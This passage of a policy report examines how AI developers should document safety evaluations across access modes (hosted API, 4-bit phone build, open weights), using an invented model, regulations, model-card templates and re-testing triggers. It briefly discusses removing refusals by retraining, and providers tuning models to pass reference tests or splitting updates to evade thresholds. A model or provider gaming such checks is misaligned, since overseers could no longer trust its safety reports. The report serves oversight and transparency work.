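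The answer under New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 may differ from California's, depending on how each law defines deployment and whether it requires a new report for an unchanged model. New York revised its law after the legislature first passed it in 2025, so summaries of the original bill may give outdated definitions.

### Models that only the developer uses

The European Commission counts a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the work the model does is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Using an unreleased model to run part of a service for customers would probably count, but using one only for research probably wouldn't.

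When a developer has to write a Model Report, it must describe its own use of the model, including to build, oversee or test other models. California's law more directly requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

### Partnership on AI's advice by type of release

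Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, addressed the differences between access modes more directly in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). A developer specifies how capable its model is and how it plans to release it, and gets a list of recommended practices for that combination. The release options are open access, a restricted API or hosted service, closed deployment within the developer's own products, and release for research.

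Partnership on AI advises developers of the most capable models to begin with restricted access and a gradual roll-out, and to consider open release only once they are confident they can manage the risks. A developer that offers an API first and publishes the weights later follows this order. But fixing the weights release for three weeks after launch leaves little time to learn from the API, especially if the developer has already promised the weights to the public.

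The guidance is voluntary and older than all the laws discussed here. It is useful because the developer has to consider the type of release before choosing safeguards. A company with two access modes could follow the process for each and compare the two lists of safeguards.

### What the public gets to see

Developers send the most detailed comparison between versions to the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's safety chapter, they publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level results and safeguards, but the measure doesn't require separate results for the API and open-weight versions.

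Developers have good reason to keep some details of their safety tests private, such as how testers got around a filter. They have less reason to withhold which version of the model produced a refusal rate, or whether the filters were on. These facts would rarely help an attacker, and people choosing between an API and a download need them.

California's transparency reports are public from the start, although developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. Developers send the summaries about internal use to the state, and these are exempt from public records requests. The law requires only a summary of the risk assessments, so a developer could comply without publishing results for each access mode.

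A member of the public may therefore know less about an open model than the AI Office does, despite having the weights. The office can read how the developer tested a retrained copy and which safeguards the developer relied on. Someone with only the weights can measure how often the model refuses requests and try to remove that behavior, but can't tell from the weights whether the developer did the same before release.

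## Should there be one report or several, and what should it record?

The law leaves developers largely free to decide how many safety documents they publish for a model. In the invented example from earlier, the model's hosted API gave harmful answers to 1% of test requests, its original weights without a filter to 4%, and its 4-bit build to 7%. If the developer ships the 4-bit build on phones, then whether it publishes one report or several, an API customer, a phone owner and someone who downloads the weights must each be able to find the figure that applies to them.

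### Four ways to organise the reports

The simplest option is one report per model. The developer describes the training and the knowledge tests once, and corrects any mistake in one place. Readers can compare the API with the download in the same document. Similarly, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) says that developers can add the background readers need about a safety test to existing model and system cards, instead of publishing another document.

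A single number quoted from the report can mislead readers. The invented model's three tests produced 60 harmful answers to 1,500 requests, or 4% overall. That matches the rate for the original weights, but it is four times the API's rate and just over half the phone build's. Quoting only the API's 1% would mislead phone owners even more, and a developer has a commercial reason to put that number on the first page.

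If each access mode has its own report, a phone owner can open the phone report and find only figures about the phone. Each report can also focus on what matters most for that mode, such as account bans for the API, updates for the phone and retraining for the open weights. Chae and colleagues partly follow this approach with a safety card template designed only for open-weight models. They exclude closed models offered as a service, because the provider can control how people use them, and say that on-device models may need an adapted version.

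Separate reports repeat a lot of material, and the developer may correct an error in only two of the three. They also make comparison harder if the developer runs different tests for each mode, and the developer could choose whichever test makes that mode look best. Adding a second cloud host, a restricted tier and three compressed files would bring the total for the invented model to eight reports. A small developer would probably write one properly and copy most of it into the others.

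A third possibility is to publish only the result of a worst-case fine-tuning test, as an upper limit for every access mode. If that limit is tolerable, the developer doesn't have to repeat its misuse tests each time it changes a filter. The limit also covers versions that other people make, as long as nobody gets more out of the model than the testers did. OpenAI relied on a test like this when it released gpt-oss, although it also published ordinary refusal rates.

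A worst-case report on the invented model might show that a retrained copy answers nearly every harmful request but gives no significant help with weapons. A regulator would find this useful, but a phone owner would learn almost nothing about ordinary use. The test also takes skilled staff and computing power that a small developer may not have.

The version of a model without safeguards isn't always the most capable. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. They suspect that training a model to stop refusing can damage its other skills, and recommend testing both versions.

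The remaining design is a common core with a short part for each access mode. The core covers the training, the tests of knowledge and any worst-case result, and each part gives the refusal rates and safeguards for one mode. The phone owner reads the core and the phone part. Similarly, McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to describe its model versions once within a single report, provided that it labels every test with the version used.

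This design has its own problems. Many people will read only the core. The developer also has to decide which results the modes share. A knowledge score, for example, belongs in the core only if the phone build does about as well as the original. Some parts may never get written. If nobody has tested the phone build, the developer should state that in the phone build's part, because readers could take a missing part to mean there was nothing to report.

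| | One report per model | One per access mode | Worst case only | Core with parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Little | A lot | Very little | Little |
| Danger of a misleading headline figure | High | Low | Exaggerates the danger of ordinary use | Low, if the core gives no overall rate |
| Comparing access modes | Easy, if the results have labels | Hard, unless the tests match | Impossible | Easy, if the tests match |
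| Cost to a small developer | Low | High | High, because of the test itself | Low to moderate |
| Versions that others run | Easy to forget | Whoever runs them can write a report | Included for misuse, if the test was thorough | Whoever runs them can add a part |

A core report with a separate part for each access mode seems best for a model offered in several ways, as long as the core doesn't give one overall safety rate. This is much like a single report with careful labels, so a developer that already publishes one doesn't need to split it. A developer that offers only an API needs only one part. The worst-case test is valuable, but it works better as a section of the core than as a replacement for everything else.

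### What to record beside each figure

Whether there is one report or several, readers can use a result only if they know what produced it. The record below has one column for each of the invented model's tests. All the details except the three results are newly invented.

| Field | Hosted API | Phone build | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | example-2026-09-01 | example-phone-1 | example-2026-09-01 |
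| File hash | Begins 3fa9 | Begins b207 | Begins 3fa9 |
| Precision | 16-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Inference software | Server engine 2.1 | Phone engine 1.4 | Server engine 2.1 |
| Chat template | Version 3 | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| System prompt | Default, version 5 | Default, version 5 | Default, version 5 |
| Filters | On, version 1.2 | None | None |
| Tools | None | None | None |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, one answer per request | Same | Same |
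| Host | Developer's public API | Test phone | Developer's test server |
| Date | September 8, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | September 8, 2026 |
| Test version | Request set 1.3, AI judge 2.0 | Same | Same |
| Harmful answers and sample size | 5 of 500 (1%) | 35 of 500 (7%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| 95% interval | 0.4–2.3% | 5.1–9.6% | 2.6–6.1% |
| Result applies to | The developer's API with the default system prompt | This build with this phone engine and the default system prompt | Unmodified 16-bit downloads with the same software, template and system prompt |
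| Reason | Direct test of the public service | Direct test of the file on the phones | The tested file has the same hash as the download |

The phone build differs from the original weights in both precision and software, so its higher rate may not come from compression alone. To find out, the developer would have to run the 4-bit file on its server. Someone who saw only the two rates, 4% and 7%, would probably blame the compression.

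The last two rows are the most important and the easiest to write badly. "It's the same model" is too vague a reason to apply a result elsewhere, whereas other people can check that the hash, precision, template and system prompt match. Readers can also see what would undermine the claim. For example, an API customer who replaces the default system prompt can see that the 1% may no longer hold.

None of the columns covers a retrained copy. If the developer runs a worst-case test, that test needs its own column, with a description of the retraining in place of the system prompt's version number. Without that column, readers may assume that the 4% applies to everything anyone does with the weights.

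The record can identify a filter or a private system prompt by version number without revealing its contents. If a detail is dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

The record shouldn't take a large developer much extra work, since its engineers need most of this information to run the test. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations. A small developer could fill in the table for one access mode in an afternoon, although running the tests would take longer.

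### A risk profile for each access mode

Each access mode also needs a *risk profile*, because a rate of harmful answers doesn't show how much harm is likely to follow. The profile sets out the harms the developer considers possible, how likely and how severe they are, and what safeguards remain. Suppose worst-case testing found that the invented model can write convincing scam messages but adds nothing significant to what people can already do in biology or hacking. Suppose too that the phone app only summarises and drafts messages.

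| Access mode | Possible harms | Likelihood | Severity | Remaining safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | Scams by people who get past the filter; bad advice to someone in distress | Low for each request, but the service has millions of users | Moderate | Trained refusals, filter, logs and bans |
| Phone build | Scams drafted in the app; harmful wording in a message to someone in distress | Higher for each request, but the app allows fewer kinds of request | Moderate | Weaker refusals, limits of the app, updates |
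| Open weights | Scams by people who retrain the model; bad advice from apps that other companies build | High for anyone willing to retrain it; lower for unmodified copies | Moderate, according to the worst-case test | Trained refusals, until someone removes them |

The phone build has the highest rate of harmful answers, but the open weights offer the least protection against a determined scammer. Ranking the three modes by their test results would not show this. Severity is similar in all three rows because the underlying ability is similar. If the worst-case test had found that the model could give serious help with biological weapons, the open-weights row would look very different.

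The likelihoods are judgements rather than measurements, especially for the open weights, whose use the developer can't see. The developer should therefore explain each one briefly so that readers can disagree with it.

### How existing schemes compare

STREAM has the most in common with this record. It consists of 28 questions about how a developer reports its chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and they say it could easily extend to other subjects, such as hacking. It assesses only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test.

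Under STREAM, a developer must state which versions of the model it tested, whether any was identical to the one it deployed, and which safeguards were active. If it tested only an earlier version, it must estimate how much the two versions differ in capability to get full credit. It must also describe the tools, compute limits and sampling settings, such as temperature. These requirements would have cleared up several of the ambiguities in xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast.

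STREAM has no separate questions about numerical precision, inference software or the host. It also treats the deployed model as a single version. If the developer of the invented model had tested only the original weights, it would have to answer "yes" for the API and "no" for the phone build when asked whether it tested the deployed version. Asking this question once for each access mode would solve the problem.

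Audit Cards, a broader proposal by Staufer and colleagues, would have every report explain who carried out the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The account of access would include whether the testers could see inside the model and whether its safeguards were on.

One study scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 for access and resources, on which seven gave minimal information and 13 gave none. Reporting varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents having average scores across all categories that ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

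Staufer and colleagues also ask evaluators to say in advance what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning, a change to a component or a new deployment context. This would be a useful extra row in the record. For the invented model's API, the row might list "a new snapshot, system prompt or filter". For a model whose weights are still private, it should include publication of the weights.

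The template from Chae and colleagues focuses more on where an open model's behaviour came from. The developer lists the models it built on, whether it trained on another model's answers, and whether people or an AI model judged the safety training. It then describes how the model responds to direct requests, role-play and jailbreaks, and gives the size and date of the test. It also records how much effort it took to remove the safeguards, which is very relevant for open weights.

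The card applies "only to this specific release", and anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. However, the template has no entry for numerical precision or a file hash. Someone could post a 4-bit copy with the original card attached, and nothing in the card would show that it described a different file.

Chae and colleagues also consider the objection that disclosure rules often fail. Earlier research found that nutrition labels and privacy notices can burden companies without helping consumers, and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of a model card are mostly technical people who can use it. They still accept that a template shouldn't contain too many items. Their own template has this problem, since it runs to several pages of tick boxes.

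An October 2026 release shows how much of this a company can do. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Gnani.AI's Evon v3.3, an open-weight model for English and eight Indian languages. The company's release bundle records identifiers for the weights and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens), the chat template, the version of the evaluation code and the sampling settings. The company tells businesses to test the exact file, precision, template and languages they plan to use, and to log those settings in case they need to investigate an incident.

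Gnani.AI also plans to release an 8-bit version that reduces the file from 63.5 GB to 32 GB. Raj and colleagues compared it with the 16-bit original on 32 accuracy tests and found an average difference of 0.06 percentage points. This is good evidence that the two versions have similar ability, but refusals can change even when accuracy does not, so the 8-bit version needs its own safety results.

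"8-bit" may also be too brief for the precision field, because only about 94% of the weights in the researchers' file are at 8 bits, and the more sensitive ones stay at 16. The file would have stayed at about 62 GB if the conversion software had missed the largest groups of weights, so the researchers check its size before accepting it. They list an identifier for the 8-bit file as work still to do. Until they publish one, nobody outside the company can match the 32 comparisons to a particular file.

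Public benchmarks can separate their results by access mode. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a test of how often chat models give harmful responses. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists "bare models", which have no external filters, separately from "AI systems", which may have them. It tells readers to use the grade for the configuration they run. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* similarly distinguishes the model from the complete product.

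On another of its result lists, MLCommons graded both Mistral Large 24.11 and the smaller Ministral 8B "Fair" through an API and "Good" with a filter on their outputs. A "Fair" model gives more than 1.5 times as many harmful responses as a reference system, and a "Good" one gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. If the reference system's rate of harmful responses were 4%, the invented model would get a "Very Good" through the API, a "Good" as open weights and a "Fair" on the phone.

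Grades like these are easy to understand but imprecise. Two "Good" systems could have rates of 2.4% and 5.6% against the same reference. A grade also needs the test version beside it, because Gemma 2 9B is "Very Good" on one of MLCommons' lists and "Good" on the other. MLCommons also left out models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the companies either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results.

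HELM, Stanford University's open-source framework for testing language models, has one entry for a model and a separate entry for each deployment through which a tester can reach it. This lets testers record different results for two hosts of the same model without listing it as two models.

Standard fields would also help software transfer records between sites. Chae and colleagues suggest that future model cards could be machine-readable and cryptographically signed. A signature would show who issued a card and whether anyone had altered it since, but a signed card could still contain the developer's mistakes or leave out a bad result.

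### Which changes should trigger a new test?

A record describes a model on one date, and the provider may change something the following week. Abraham and Bucknall argue that rules about "material" or "substantial" changes are too vague to show when a provider has to act. They propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
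| Drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, tool, search method, tokenizer, computing budget or rule for routing requests | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

If the invented model's developer replaced its API filter, the component trigger would apply straight away, even if the new filter worked just as well. If the rate of harmful answers then rose from 1% to 4%, the capability trigger might require a full evaluation. (Despite its name, this trigger also covers refusals.)

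The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a provider knows when it has changed a system prompt and doesn't have to measure anything. It also covers changes that many current rules miss because those rules focus on the weights. The other two triggers need thresholds, but Abraham and Bucknall describe any numbers as illustrative and don't try to settle which behaviours matter or how much drift is too much.

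Choosing a number is harder than it may seem. Suppose the invented developer tests 500 requests before and after each update, and must repeat its full evaluation if the rate of harmful answers rises by more than 2 points. Even if the true rate stays at 4%, the difference between two samples of this size has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96}{500}} \approx 0.0124$$

or 1.24 points. Chance alone would set off the trigger after about one update in 20. The same test would miss a real rise from 4% to 7% about a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real changes, and only a larger sample would improve both.

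Providers could also game the thresholds by adjusting the model until it passes the reference tests while its behaviour gets worse elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that any system like this has this weakness. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but accept that neither would solve the problem completely.

A provider could exploit the 2-point threshold without changing the tests. If it compares each version only with the one before, three updates that each add 1.5 points would raise the rate by 4.5 points without setting off the trigger. Comparing every update with the last fully evaluated version would prevent this.

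Outsiders need permission to check whether a provider has crossed a threshold, and many terms of service restrict benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall therefore pair the triggers with a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public policy. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

Abraham and Bucknall's proposal is for hosted models, and they leave open weights to future work. Part of the proposal carries over to open weights quite easily, since a new file hash could trigger a new record. But many people can make new files, and the original developer may never hear about them.

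### Who should update which part?

Whoever controls a setting should record it. Otherwise, the developer can't know which precision a host uses, or the host how the developer trained the model.

| Who | What they should record and keep up to date |
|---|---|
| Developer | The core, any worst-case result, and the results for the original weights and its own API |
| Inference host | Precision, inference software, filters, default system prompt and the date of each change |
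| Phone maker | The hash and precision of the build, the limits of the app, and results for the build on its phones |
| App company | Its own system prompt, tools and filters, and tests of the finished product |
| Anyone who compresses or retrains a model and publishes the result | A new hash, what they changed, which earlier results still apply and why, and at least a short safety test |

Some hosts already do part of this, such as Together AI with its precision labels and Replicate with its hashes. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the other hosts could disclose more and have chosen not to. A host that saves money by compressing models, for example, may not want to advertise it.

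Chae and colleagues recommend that people who modify a model at least spot-check the main safety scenarios, even after a change that seems minor. They also want the new card to show which parts of the old one remain valid. This is a sensible minimum for a volunteer who posts a 4-bit copy, since the EU's rules probably don't require that person to document anything.

Many volunteers still won't run a test. Before listing a file, a site that hosts model files could ask for the file's hash, its precision and either a safety result or the words "not tested". The site could calculate the hash itself. An entry of "not tested" would be more useful than a copy of the developer's model card.

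Developers can make testing easier by publishing their test requests, the judge's instructions and the original model's score. A host or volunteer could then run the same 500 requests and compare the results. But anyone could train a model to pass a public test, so developers should keep some requests private for occasional checks.

Developers shouldn't ignore what happens after release, even if each record is the responsibility of whoever controls the settings. If a developer knows that most people will run its model at 4 bits, it should test at least one popular 4-bit version and publish the result. It doesn't have to test every version that others make, but it is usually better able to test the common ones than the people who download them.

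Someone who retrains a model at home and never publishes it won't fill in a record, so the developer's worst-case test is the only entry that covers them.
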